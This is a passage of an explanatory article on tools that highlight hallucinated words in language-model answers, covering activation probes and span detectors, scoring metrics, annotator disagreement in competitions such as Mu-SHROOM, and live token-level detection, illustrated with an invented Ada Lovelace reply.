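# Marking the false words in AI-generated text to help people check it

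## What does it mean to mark the false part of an answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often mix true statements with false ones in the same confident prose. Researchers call such fluent but false or unsupported output hallucination. Some of them build tools that mark it, usually by colouring or underlining words, so that a person checking the answer knows where to look first. Suppose someone asks a model who Ada Lovelace was and gets this (invented) reply:

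> Ada Lovelace, the daughter of Lord Byron, was born in London in 1815. In 1848 she published her notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She married Babbage and died in London in 1852.

The notes came out in 1843, not 1848, and Lovelace married William King, not Babbage, who was her friend and collaborator. A good marking tool would highlight only "1848" and the claim about the marriage.

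### Tokens, spans, entities and claims

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It might write "1848" as two tokens, "184" and "8", in which case only the "8" is wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of "born in 2002", where the error may be only in the last two digits. A span is any continuous stretch of text, such as "1848" or "In 1848 she published her notes". An entity is something one can look up, such as a name, date, place or citation.

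A claim is a single statement that someone can check as true or false. Claims are harder to pick out in the text than entities are. One claim in the reply is that Lovelace died in 1852, but the words that express it are separated by other words in the last sentence, and a checker has to work out who "she" is before looking anything up.

The wrong date is easy to mark because it is a single false entity. The marriage is harder because Lovelace and Babbage both existed, and the word "married" is not false on its own. An editor could correct the sentence by changing "Babbage" to "William King" or by changing "married" to "worked with", and each correction would put the mark on a different word. Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational and treat them as the main limitation of a detector aimed at entities. Their labelling system tended to label a longer phrase in these cases, such as "elected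 to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the academy is real but the election may not have happened.

Whether a statement counts as false also depends on what it is checked against. Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with a source that someone has supplied to the model. If the user had pasted in an article that misprinted the date as 1848 and left out where Lovelace died, "1848" would be faithful to the article but untrue, and "died in London" would be true even though the article didn't support it, which makes it unfaithful. Belikova and Rykov (2026) make the same distinction in *Mycelium*, a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, and also allow for evidence that neither supports nor contradicts a statement. The meaning of a tool's marks depends on how it treats these undecided cases. Obeso and colleagues count an entity as hallucinated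 both when a web search fails to support it and when the search finds too little to tell. A mark learned from such labels therefore means something closer to "a web search did not confirm this" than to "this is false".

### How often leading models guess

Newer models get more facts right, but they still present guesses as facts. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The test originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. In October 2026 the firm revised it, dropping questions that had become too easy or were public (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools such as web search, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

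Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it should have declined to answer. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thus guessed more readily than the GPT-6 Astra it replaced.

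The 59% rate counts only the questions the model did not get right, so the share of all its answers that are false is lower. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. Since the net score is in effect the share right minus the share wrong, about 12% of its answers must be wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets only 58% right, but it guesses on so few of the rest that under 5% of its answers are wrong, which leaves fewer false statements to find than Claude Fable 5.2 does.

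These questions are short, and a model writing a long answer with a search engine may do better or worse. Still, models have improved. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for every wrong one, on a question set without the easiest items. Errors at that rate create their own problem, because after six correct statements a reader has little reason to check the seventh.

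### Who does the checking

The people who check model output, the overseers, want different things from a mark. Developers pay raters to judge answers and then train models on those judgements, so a rater who misses the false claim about the Babbage marriage helps to reward it. A professional editor has to correct the text and is responsible for the result. An ordinary reader mostly wants to know what to believe and has little time to check.

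A single verdict on a long answer doesn't help any of them much. An editor who is told that the Lovelace reply "contains an error" still has to check the whole reply. Belikova and Rykov note that response-level verdicts are useful for comparing models or filtering output, but that they don't show where the error is or how much of the text it affects.

Labeling a whole answer as faulty is also of little use when the answer is long. Suppose one claim in fifty is false and errors are independent. An answer with a hundred claims then has only about a 13% chance of being free of error. A detector that labeled every such answer faulty, without reading any of them, would be right about 87% of the time but would not help anyone find the errors.

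The thorough alternative is to extract every claim and search for evidence on each. Pipelines that do this exist, but Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches and further calls to a language model. This workload has led to interest in methods that need less computation and only point to the false part.

### Two kinds of detector

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in a text at every layer of its network. The activations contain the information the model has computed so far about the token and the words before it, and the model uses them to choose the next token.

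An activation probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train the probe to predict whether each token belongs to something false. The working assumption is that a model's internal state differs between recalling a date and making one up, even when the wording is equally confident. A probe doesn't look anything up, takes very little compute, and can score each token while the model is still writing.

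A span detector is a separate model that developers fine-tune or prompt to read the finished text, sometimes alongside a source document, and return the passages it classifies as false or unsupported. It has no access to activations, so developers can use it on the output of any model, including those whose owners keep the internals private. A probe needs the internals of some model, normally the one that wrote the text.

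### From score to judgement

With either kind of detector, correcting an error takes several steps. The detector produces a score, say between 0 and 1. If the score passes a set threshold, the interface shows a highlight, which is a visible mark on particular words. A person then looks at the highlight and judges whether those words are false.

People choose different thresholds, even within one project. In their illustrations, Obeso and colleagues hide scores below 0.4 for a legal text, 0.25 for a medical one and 0.30 for a piece of mathematics. A token scoring 0.35 would be coloured in the medical and mathematical examples but not in the legal one.

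Designers also have to choose how much text to highlight. If the "8" in "1848" scores high, the interface could colour the digit, the year or the whole sentence.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Take the false marriage:

- The detector may score it low, because both names are real and often occur together.
- The score may be middling, and the threshold hides it.
- The score may clear the threshold, but the interface colours only "Babbage", and the reader takes this as doubt about who designed the engine.
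- The mark may be in the right place, and a reader in a hurry passes over it.

The tool can also make the opposite mistake, wrongly marking "1815" and leading an editor to change a correct year. Overreliance means following an AI system or its marks where they are wrong, and it includes treating unmarked text as if someone had already checked it. A detector's accuracy score therefore cannot show whether people will catch more errors with its help. If a poor detector's marks don't help readers, better marks still might.

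### Counting hits and false alarms

The usual measures of a detector are easy to work out on the Lovelace reply, which makes ten claims, two false and eight true. The claims are who her father was, the place and year of her birth, that she published notes on the engine, the year she published them, that the engine was a mechanical computer, that Babbage designed it, her marriage, and the place and year of her death.

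A detector might give the false date a score of 0.9 and the false marriage 0.25. Among the true claims, it might give the birth year 0.6, the death in London 0.5, Byron's fatherhood 0.3, and the other five less than 0.1. At a threshold of 0.4, it would flag the date, the birth year and the death in London, of which only the date is false.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are really false, here one in three. Recall is the share of false items that the detector flags, one in two. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum, which comes to 0.40. The false positive rate is the share of correct items that the detector wrongly flags, two out of eight. All of these move with the threshold:

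| Threshold | Claims flagged | Really false | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 0.40 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 100% | 0.57 | 37.5% |

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a detector without using a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random false item above a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two false and eight true claims make sixteen pairs. The wrong date outscores all eight true claims and the claim about the marriage outscores five, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Even with that AUC, two of the three marks the reader sees at a threshold of 0.4 are on true claims.

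Precision also depends on the share of claims that are false. If recall stays at one half and the false positive rate at one quarter, but the answer contains 82 claims, still with only two false, the detector now catches one error and raises twenty false alarms. Its precision falls below 5%, although it is no worse at telling true claims from false ones. This matters more as the models that write the answers improve, because a smaller share of their claims is false.

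The counts above are of claims, and counting the same marks by token, character or sentence would give different numbers. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the unit of annotation and the metric that goes with it. These counts also all need an answer key that fixes which words are false, but annotators given the same text often draw the boundaries in different places.

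## Do people agree on which words are false?

Researchers train and test detectors on text that people have marked by hand. Annotators judge up to three things about each AI-generated answer: whether it contains an error, what type of error it is, and where the error begins and ends. They can agree that an answer contains an error and what type it is, but still mark different words.

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in French. A model was asked what the black sheep in a photograph was doing, and it replied in two sentences that the sheep was grazing with its head down. Three annotators all found an error and classed it as an invention, meaning something that isn't in the image. One marked four separate phrases, including "mouton noir" (black sheep) and "brouter l'herbe" (grazing on the grass). Another marked two longer stretches,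 and the third marked the whole answer. Averaged over pairs of these annotators, the characters both marked make up only 59% of those either marked.

### Whether, what and where

People agree almost completely on whether an answer contains an error when they can see the correct answer. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition for hallucination detectors, two annotators compared 17 models' answers with verified answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

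Agreement drops when annotators have to work out for themselves what is true. Mickus and colleagues had three annotators check each of 20,000 answers to questions about images, in four languages. Five models wrote 18,400 of the answers, and people wrote the other 1,600 with deliberate errors. Two annotators agreed on whether an answer contained an error for roughly 70% of randomly chosen model answers and 79% of the human-written ones. After correcting for the 50% agreement expected from guessing, the scores were 0.41 and 0.57.

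Some of this disagreement comes from the definition of an error. Under the annotators' instructions, "This is a beach in Thailand" counted as a hallucination if the photograph showed an ordinary tropical beach, but a model could name Paris if the Eiffel Tower was in view. In less clear cases, the label depends on what the annotator recognises. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), who built a detector with the same data, found that annotators had marked some correctly identified places as hallucinations because nothing in the image spelled out the name.

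Annotators can agree fairly easily on the type of an error if they know where to look. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert one error into each of a set of correct texts, either a wrong entity, a wrong relation between entities, or an unsupported statement. Two native speakers per language saw the original and altered texts together and named the type of error. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 in English, 0.79 in Arabic, 0.76 in Turkish and 0.74 in Hindi. They didn't have to find the error themselves, because they could compare the two versions to see which words had changed.

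Mickus and colleagues' annotators had no such help. The table shows how much they agreed on the model-written answers. The presence and type figures are corrected for chance, much as kappa is, and the last two columns give the average overlap between two annotators' marks.

| Language | Presence of an error | Type, if all three found an error | Overlap of marks | Overlap of marks with the same type |
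|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Italian | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Chinese | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

In every language except French, annotators seem to agree least about where the false words are, but the comparison is rough. An overlap of 0.43 can't be compared directly with a chance-corrected score of 0.46 because they are on different scales. The overlap figures also include disagreement about whether there are any false words at all, since an annotator who marks nothing has no overlap with one who marks a phrase.

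*MisSpans* (2026), a study of false statements in fake news stories, provides a cleaner test because it scores the same pairs of marks in two ways. Two annotators' marks matched much more often when any overlap counted than when the marks had to be identical, so the annotators had mostly found the same false statements but disagreed about where they started or ended.

Instructions can narrow these differences but don't remove them. Mickus and colleagues told annotators to mark the fewest characters that would need to change to correct the answer, and to avoid marking whole sentences. One annotator still marked everything about the sheep. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, a collection of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) asked for "minimal but complete" marks, with enough text to identify the error. For the false marriage in the Lovelace reply, an annotator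 following the fewest-characters rule would mark only "Babbage" or only "married", while one following the "complete" rule would mark "married Babbage". Half the marks in the Arabic collection are six words or longer, and only 8% are a single word.

Neither rule settles whether to mark true details attached to a false one. If a model describes a red van as a red bus, one annotator may mark "bus" and another "red bus". Ehsan and colleagues found this inconsistency in the marks they studied.

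### How Mu-SHROOM keeps the disagreement

Many datasets contain only one agreed set of marks per answer, which hides how much the annotators disagreed. Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition for detectors that mark false spans, kept each annotator's marks. Its organisers collected answers from language models in 14 languages and asked several people to mark which characters of each answer's text were hallucinated, using Wikipedia pages as references. According to ODESIA's *mu shroom 2025 es* (2025), a catalogue entry for the Spanish part of the data, the organisers released the raw marks with a code identifying each annotator.

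The organisers pooled the marks into two answer keys, called the "hard" and "soft" labels. The hard label covers text that more than half of the annotators marked, and the soft label covers text that at least one marked (*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025, a paper by one of the competing teams). The soft label also records how many annotators marked each character.

Suppose eleven annotators read "She married Babbage". All eleven mark "Babbage", seven mark "married", and two mark "She". The hard label is then "married Babbage". The soft label gives "Babbage" a value of 1, "married" 0.64 and "She" 0.18.

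Mu-SHROOM scores detectors against the hard label by how much the text they mark overlaps with the text marked in the label. It scores them against the soft label by rank correlation, which is high if the detector gives higher probabilities to the characters that more people marked. A detector can therefore do well on the soft label without marking exactly where the error ends.

### Scoring one mark against two annotators

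Two annotators can both be reasonable and still give the same detector very different scores. Suppose a detector marks "married Babbage", which is 15 characters including the space. One annotator has marked only "Babbage", which is 7 characters, and another has marked "She married Babbage", which is 19. Let P be the set of characters the detector marks and G the set the annotator marks. Four common ways to compare them are:

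- **Exact span F1** counts a predicted span as correct only if it starts and ends where an annotated span does. It is 2 × (matching spans) ÷ (predicted spans + annotated spans).
- **Character F1** counts shared characters: 2 × |P ∩ G| ÷ (|P| + |G|).
- **Character overlap**, also called intersection over union, is the number of characters in both sets divided by the number in either: |P ∩ G| ÷ |P ∪ G|.
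- **Span Coverage F1**, which Belikova and Rykov propose, counts whole spans. Its precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside an annotated span. Its recall is the share of annotated spans that contain at least one entire predicted span. The score is their harmonic mean, as with any F1, or 0 if both are 0.

The last two rows of the table show what happens if the detector marks only the first letter of "Babbage".

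| Detector's mark | Annotator's mark | Exact span F1 | Character F1 | Character overlap | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| married Babbage | Babbage | 0 | 14/22 = 0.64 | 7/15 = 0.47 | 0 |
| married Babbage | She married Babbage | 0 | 30/34 = 0.88 | 15/19 = 0.79 | 1 |
| B | Babbage | 0 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 1/7 = 0.14 | 1 |
| B | She married Babbage | 0 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 1/19 = 0.05 | 1 |

Exact matching gives no credit for any of these marks, although "married Babbage" describes the error well. Character F1 and character overlap both give partial credit, and they always rank two marks on the same answer in the same order because F1 equals 2 × overlap ÷ (1 + overlap).

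Span Coverage F1 gives full credit to a detector's mark that is narrower than the annotator's, but none to one that is wider by even a character. This makes sense if the annotator's span is a region that contains the error and the narrower mark just locates the error more precisely.

A single letter gets full credit for the same reason. The "B" lies inside the annotated span, so precision is 1, and the annotated span contains a predicted one, so recall is 1. The formula does not measure how much of the span the detector covered. Belikova and Rykov tested this by marking one character inside every annotated span in a set of real answers. The marks had a Span Coverage F1 of 1.000, although they covered only 3.1% of the annotated characters on average (a character overlap of 0.031). Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting the new measure together with one that depends on the amount of overlap.

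The choice of measure also changes detectors' scores. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector of errors in answers about images averages 64.0 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit when a predicted span partly overlaps an annotated one. The average is 57.6 on a measure that counts a predicted span only if the overlap is at least one half.

### One annotator against the others

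Mu-SHROOM keeps each annotator's marks separate, so researchers can score a person as if they were a detector. Belikova and Rykov did this with 154 English answers from the competition, using 1,665 sets of marks, or nearly eleven per answer.

They first compared the annotators in pairs. In 6,280 pairs, both annotators had marked something and their marks differed. In 1,403 of these (22.3%), one annotator's marks lay within the other's, and both had marked the same number of separate stretches of text. For example, one might mark "Babbage" and the other "married Babbage". These annotators plausibly saw the same error but included different amounts of the text around it.

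In the other 77.7%, the marks might overlap only in part, fall in different places, or divide the text into a different number of stretches. So a measure that doesn't penalize narrower marks accounts for only part of the disagreement.

Belikova and Rykov then treated each annotator in turn as the "detector" and built the answer key from everyone else's marks. One version of the key contained the characters that a majority of the others had marked, and another contained every character that any of them had marked.

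| Measure | Score against the majority | Score against all marks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Character overlap | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

A typical annotator gets a character F1 of about 0.65 against the majority. A detector with the same score on this data would be about as close to the consensus as a person typically is, though 0.65 could easily look poor without that comparison.

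The columns also show how much the scores depend on the answer key. The annotators' marks are the same in both columns, but combining everyone's marks makes the spans in the key wider. Exact matches become rare, so exact span F1 falls by three quarters. Span Coverage F1 rises by more than 80% because a narrow mark is more likely to fall inside a wide one.

### Checking someone else's marks

Some datasets report much higher agreement on where the errors are. *HalluTruthQA-4K*, by Bekhouche and colleagues, reports a character F1 of 0.88 and a character overlap of 0.83, but for a different task. One expert in each of four subjects marked the errors, and two research assistants then reviewed the experts' records, including the boundaries of the marks. The figures compare each expert's marks with the reviewers' corrections, before the expert settled any disputes.

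A reviewer who sees a sensible mark has little reason to move it by a word or two. Someone starting from unmarked text has to choose where the mark starts and ends, and several choices are often reasonable. An F1 of 0.88 therefore shows that the reviewers found most of the experts' marks acceptable, but not that they would have drawn the same ones.

Reviewing probably explains only part of the gap between 0.88 and Mu-SHROOM's 0.65. The Arabic questions had verified answers, the experts had removed questions with several defensible answers, and a single model had written all the responses. These conditions also help explain the kappa of 0.92 for whether a response contained an error. Agreement on type was somewhat lower, at 0.86 for five broad types and 0.80 for 22 narrow ones. Agreement on location was therefore not clearly the weakest here, although it usually is when people mark independently.

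*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also relies on people's opinions of existing marks. With help from a language model, raters gave the marks on solutions to mathematics and science problems 4.63 out of 5 overall, 4.69 for accuracy (whether the marked text really contained errors) and 4.57 for completeness (whether the marks covered the major errors). For computer code, accuracy scored lower than completeness, at 4.40 and 4.69, which the paper attributes to unclear boundaries in code.

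High scores of this kind are relevant to highlighting tools because people using them also look at marks they didn't make. They may accept either "married Babbage" or "Babbage" as the marked text. But the same tolerance makes reviewing a weak check on the answer key, since a reviewer focused on the existing marks may overlook an unmarked error.

Choosing units with obvious boundaries also helps. Most names and dates have them, and Obeso and colleagues found that machine and human labels for entities matched 84% of the time.

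### Does human disagreement limit a detector's score?

Ehsan and colleagues write that disagreement between annotators "sets a practical upper bound on detector performance". The reasoning is that a detector can't agree with two annotators who contradict each other. This is true, but the upper bound depends on how the test combines the annotators' marks, and it is not the same as their level of agreement.

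Disagreement between annotators limits a detector's average score when the answer key is one person's marks. The annotators who marked "Babbage" and "She married Babbage" overlap on 7 of 19 characters, or 0.37. If a test picks one of them at random as the key, a detector that always marks "Babbage" is equally likely to score 1 or 0.37, for an average of 0.68. No mark can do better on average, so a perfect average is impossible, but the limit is still well above the 0.37 that the annotators score against each other.

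Pooling the marks can remove this limit. A majority vote produces a single key, and a detector that has learned what most people mark could match it perfectly even if no individual annotator does. Belikova and Rykov found an overlap of 0.561 between one annotator and the majority, a human benchmark that a detector could exceed. Soft labels keep the disagreement in the key by recording the share of annotators who marked each word. In the example with eleven annotators, a detector that gives "Babbage" a probability of 1, "married" 0.64 and "She" 0.18 correlates perfectly with the key.

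When only a few people mark the false words, the answer key depends heavily on who they are. SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition that used Mickus and colleagues' data, had three annotators for nearly every answer. Its overlap measure counts every character that at least one of them marked (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*). Ehsan and colleagues found that 80–86% of these characters, depending on the language, were marked by only one annotator. Three other people would probably have produced a rather different key, and there is no way to predict whose marking habits a detector will be scored against.

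The best average overlap among the 27 teams was 0.51. The leading systems reached 0.48 in English, 0.52 in French, 0.48 in Italian and 0.53 in Chinese. All four scores are higher than the overlap between two annotators on the model-written answers, which ranged from 0.35 in English to 0.43 in Italian and Chinese. Agreement between pairs of people is therefore not an upper limit on how well a system can score.

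They don't show that the detectors mark errors better than people do, because the two sets of figures differ in several ways:

- The detectors faced the combined marks of three people, while the human figures compare one person with another.
- About a third of the competition's test answers were human-written, and people agree more on those.
- The annotators had marked nothing in 15.5–25.5% of the test answers. A detector gets full credit for leaving such an answer blank, so one that never marked anything would still earn that much of the total.

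Differences between languages only partly support the idea that annotator agreement limits detector scores. English had the lowest overlap between annotators, and Ehsan and colleagues attribute both this and the lower detector scores to its longer answers. But annotators agreed more on where the false words were in Italian than in French, and the leading detector did worse in Italian.

Some of the disagreement is predictable. Ehsan and colleagues had five models mark each answer independently and kept the characters that at least two had marked. In their own tests, these combined marks overlapped more with the human marks than any single model's did in all four languages. In English, the overlap was 0.393, compared with 0.373 for the best single model. Characters marked by more models also tended to be marked by more annotators. On average, 0.11 of the three annotators marked a character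 that no model had marked, and 2.07 marked a character that all five had. The correlation across characters was a moderate 0.39, so much of the variation between people remained unexplained.

*CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a similar, earlier system from a team in Mu-SHROOM. It gives several language models different roles and has them mark the same answer, in imitation of a group of human annotators. Such systems are designed to reproduce the spread of opinion, which suits a soft label. It is less clear that an editor wants this, because a faint mark might mean that few people would call the text false, or that most would call it false but only some would include that word.

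An answer key depends less on individual habits when more people annotate, so Mu-SHROOM, with about eleven annotators, has an advantage over SHROOM-Visions, with three. Extra annotators help less with errors that most people overlook. Some of Mickus and colleagues' annotators marked nothing in answers where the writer had deliberately planted a mistake. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a model audited 2,524 annotated spans that a detector had missed and classified 64% of them as human labelling errors. A detector loses points when it is right and the key is wrong, so its score can understate how well it finds errors.

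## Should the mark fall on a word, a name, a claim or a sentence?

Annotators agree fairly well on where a name or date ends, and punctuation shows where a sentence ends. Claims have no such clear boundaries, but they are what people check. A designer who picks the unit that is easiest to mark may therefore mark something other than the error.

### What each unit can express

A token is the most precise unit to mark. A mark on the last "8" of "1848" shows which digit to change. But false tokens rarely occur alone. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, measured this in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked text that a supplied document contradicted or didn't support. The token after a false one was false 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a correct one. The median false stretch was five tokens, so a single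 marked token is usually part of a longer error.

Obeso and colleagues chose to mark entities partly because a detector can score them as the model writes them. They told their labelling model to return only the entity itself, such as "Sarah Chen" and not "Dr. Sarah Chen from MIT". They also required each entity to be correct in its sentence, not merely to exist. Under that rule, "Babbage" in "She married Babbage" is an error if she married someone else. A reader who sees only his name marked would know to look him up, but not that the marriage is the claim to check.

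A claim such as "Ada Lovelace married Charles Babbage" shows what to look up. But to get that claim from "She married Babbage", a checker has to replace the pronoun and add the first name, so the claim no longer lines up with the tokens of the original sentence. The checker also has to wait until the model has finished the sentence. The number of claims depends on how the text is split. "Died in London in 1852" could be one claim or two, so if only the year were wrong, either all or half of the claims would be false. Belikova and Rykov warn that, for this reason, claim-level scores from different ways of splitting a text aren't interchangeable.

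Sentences need no rewording and are easy to find, but they often combine several claims. The last sentence of the Lovelace reply contains one false claim and two true ones.

### Errors with no natural place

Some passages are wrong even though every name, date and number in them is right.

Sometimes the only error is in how a sentence connects two facts. One phrase in Obeso and colleagues' data is "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". If the agreement did fail and Jackson did oppose it, but it failed for another reason, then the only false words are "due to", which nobody can look up. A mark on "Jackson" would be easier to understand, but it would suggest that the model had named the wrong senator. Here too the labelling model marked the whole phrase. Such long marks seem to be the exception, since half the phrases it marked were five tokens or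 shorter and only about a tenth were longer than 13.

Obeso and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, for a treatment plan for a woman with mania three days after giving birth. The answer described lithium and valproate as "generally considered compatible with breastfeeding" and gave a dose of lithium. Obeso and colleagues say that the description overstates the safety of lithium and that the dose is too low for acute mania. A tool can mark the dose because it is a number. The overstatement comes from a missing qualification, so a token-level mark would have to fall on the word "compatible", which is too strong, or on the place where a warning should go.

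The same answer advised monitoring drug levels in the infant. Leaving that out would have made the answer more dangerous without making any remaining word less true. A detector can only score tokens in the text, so the mark for an omission would have to go on a nearby word, such as "breastfeeding", and the reader would still need a note explaining what was missing.

A sentence can draw a false conclusion from true statements, as in "Babbage was born in 1791 and Lovelace in 1815, so Lovelace was the elder." A mark on "elder" would work well enough here, since both dates are right. Choosing a word to mark is harder when the conclusion is true but doesn't follow. If the sentence ended "so Babbage designed the engine", the only word left to mark would be "so".

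In a long piece of reasoning, the mark should ideally fall on the step that went wrong, which may come well before the wrong answer. Obeso and colleagues tried their probes on mathematics problems, but they scored each solution by its highest-scoring token and compared that score with whether the final answer was correct. This tests whether a probe can recognise a wrong solution, but not whether the highest score falls on the faulty step.

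### Scoring text before it is finished

A detector that runs while the model is writing has only the text so far, so it can't catch the false year in the Lovelace reply before the final "8". Obeso and colleagues allow for this by giving an entity the highest score of any of its tokens, so a high score on the last digit is enough to flag the whole date. A live display then has to either colour only the end of the date or go back and colour the rest.

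Other errors are easiest to detect at their first token. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested signals based on word probabilities on the RAGTruth answers of four open models. One signal, entropy, is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It separated the first token of a false span from correct tokens with an AUC close to 0.8, though this varied a lot between answers. For later tokens in the span, the AUC was barely above 0.5, which is chance level.

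A tool that relies on word probabilities may mark only the beginning of an invented name. This is probably because many names are plausible at the start, but the first few words largely determine the rest. Once a made-up reference begins "Journal of the American Cer", for example, the rest of the title is almost certain.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how long live detectors take to react. These detectors didn't use activations. They worked from features such as word probabilities and overlap with the source document. One of them kept a running total of the evidence, which it updated at each token:

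S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + s(t))

Here s(t) is positive if token t looks more like false text than correct text, and negative if it looks more like correct text. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The max stops a long correct passage from building up a negative total that would delay the next alarm.

Itkin set the threshold to allow an average of one false alarm per 100 correct tokens. The detector then caught the first error in only 24% of the faulty answers, and its alarms came an average of 11.5 tokens after the error began. Using the same scores without the running total, it caught 30%, with an average delay of 13.4 tokens. Since half the false stretches in RAGTruth are no longer than five tokens, many alarms probably come after the false stretch has ended, which makes their position a poor guide to where the mark should go.

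In theory, a detector could react much faster. If each false token supplies an average of D units of evidence, and the detector may raise one false alarm every γ tokens, the average delay can't be much below ln γ ÷ D. With Itkin's estimate of 3.5 for D and a γ of 100, that limit is about 1.3 tokens. But the trained detector extracted only 0.78 units per token, which raises the limit to 5.9 tokens. The formula doesn't account for the rest of the delay. It assumes that each token's evidence is independent and that the detector has a long time to collect it. Itkin expects better features, perhaps including activations, to help more than a larger detector would.

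Waiting for more text also helps. In the study of runs of false tokens mentioned earlier, Itkin trained a network to label each token using the text on both sides of it. Its AUC was 0.840, compared with 0.765 for a network of similar size that scored each token alone. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) describes a method that generates possible next sentences and uses them to judge the current one. Detection generally improved as the generated text extended further ahead, because a false sentence tends to lead to more false sentences. However, generating the extra sentences takes more computation, and waiting for them reduces the speed that makes live marking attractive.

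### Carrying a verdict back to the text

A tool that checks claims after the model has finished can use the whole answer, but it then has to find the words that express each false claim. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* compares three ways of doing this. The false claim about a marriage in the Lovelace reply shows how they differ.

**Substring match** avoids rewording by having a language model compare the answer with search results and copy out the unsupported words. A program then looks for the same string in the answer. If the model returns "married Babbage", the program finds it once, in the right place. If the model returns only "Babbage", a simple search finds the first "Babbage" in the answer, which is in the correct statement about who designed the engine. If the model changes the phrase to "married Charles Babbage", the search finds nothing.

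**Fact-to-span mapping** starts from reworded claims. The system builds a graph of entities and their relations from the search results, splits the answer into claims, and checks each claim against the graph. If it rejects "Ada Lovelace married Charles Babbage", a language model then has to find the matching words in the answer, and could reasonably choose "She married Babbage", "married Babbage" or just "Babbage".

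With **edit distance**, the model corrects the answer with as few changes as it can, and a program finds the smallest set of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original into the correction. The program marks the original words that the correction deletes or replaces, so the model doesn't have to point them out. If the corrected sentence begins "She married William King", the program marks the right occurrence of "Babbage" because it has aligned the two texts.

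That correction takes two edits, though. Changing the sentence to "She befriended Babbage" takes only one, and would move the mark to "married". A correction that only adds words produces no mark, so this method can't show an omission, or an overstatement that the model fixes by adding a warning.

| Method | What the model might return | What the program marks | Character overlap on English test answers |
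|---|---|---|---|
| Substring match | "married Babbage" | married Babbage | 0.56 |
| Fact-to-span mapping | "She married Babbage", for the rejected fact | She married Babbage | 0.22 |
| Edit distance | "She married William King" | Babbage | 0.53 |

The overlap scores come from Mu-SHROOM, the competition described earlier, and the examples are invented. For comparison, members of the UCSC team who marked the English practice answers by hand had an average overlap score of 0.43.

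The scores compare whole systems, which also differ in how they find errors. The edit-distance system used OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, while the other two used the smaller GPT-4o mini. When the team looked at the fact-to-span system's output, though, they found that it identified false facts reasonably well but that its mapping of those facts to spans was "extremely unreliable". Newer models would probably do better, but they would still have to choose among several defensible spans.

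### Scoring the tokens that imply a claim

A claim-level factuality probe scores each claim using the tokens that imply it, so the score stays linked to the text. A language model first extracts the claims and lists the tokens behind each one, which may not be adjacent. For the claim that Lovelace died in 1852, the tokens would be "She died" and "in 1852", but not "in London". The probe combines those tokens' activations or scores into one score for the claim, and the interface can colour the same tokens.

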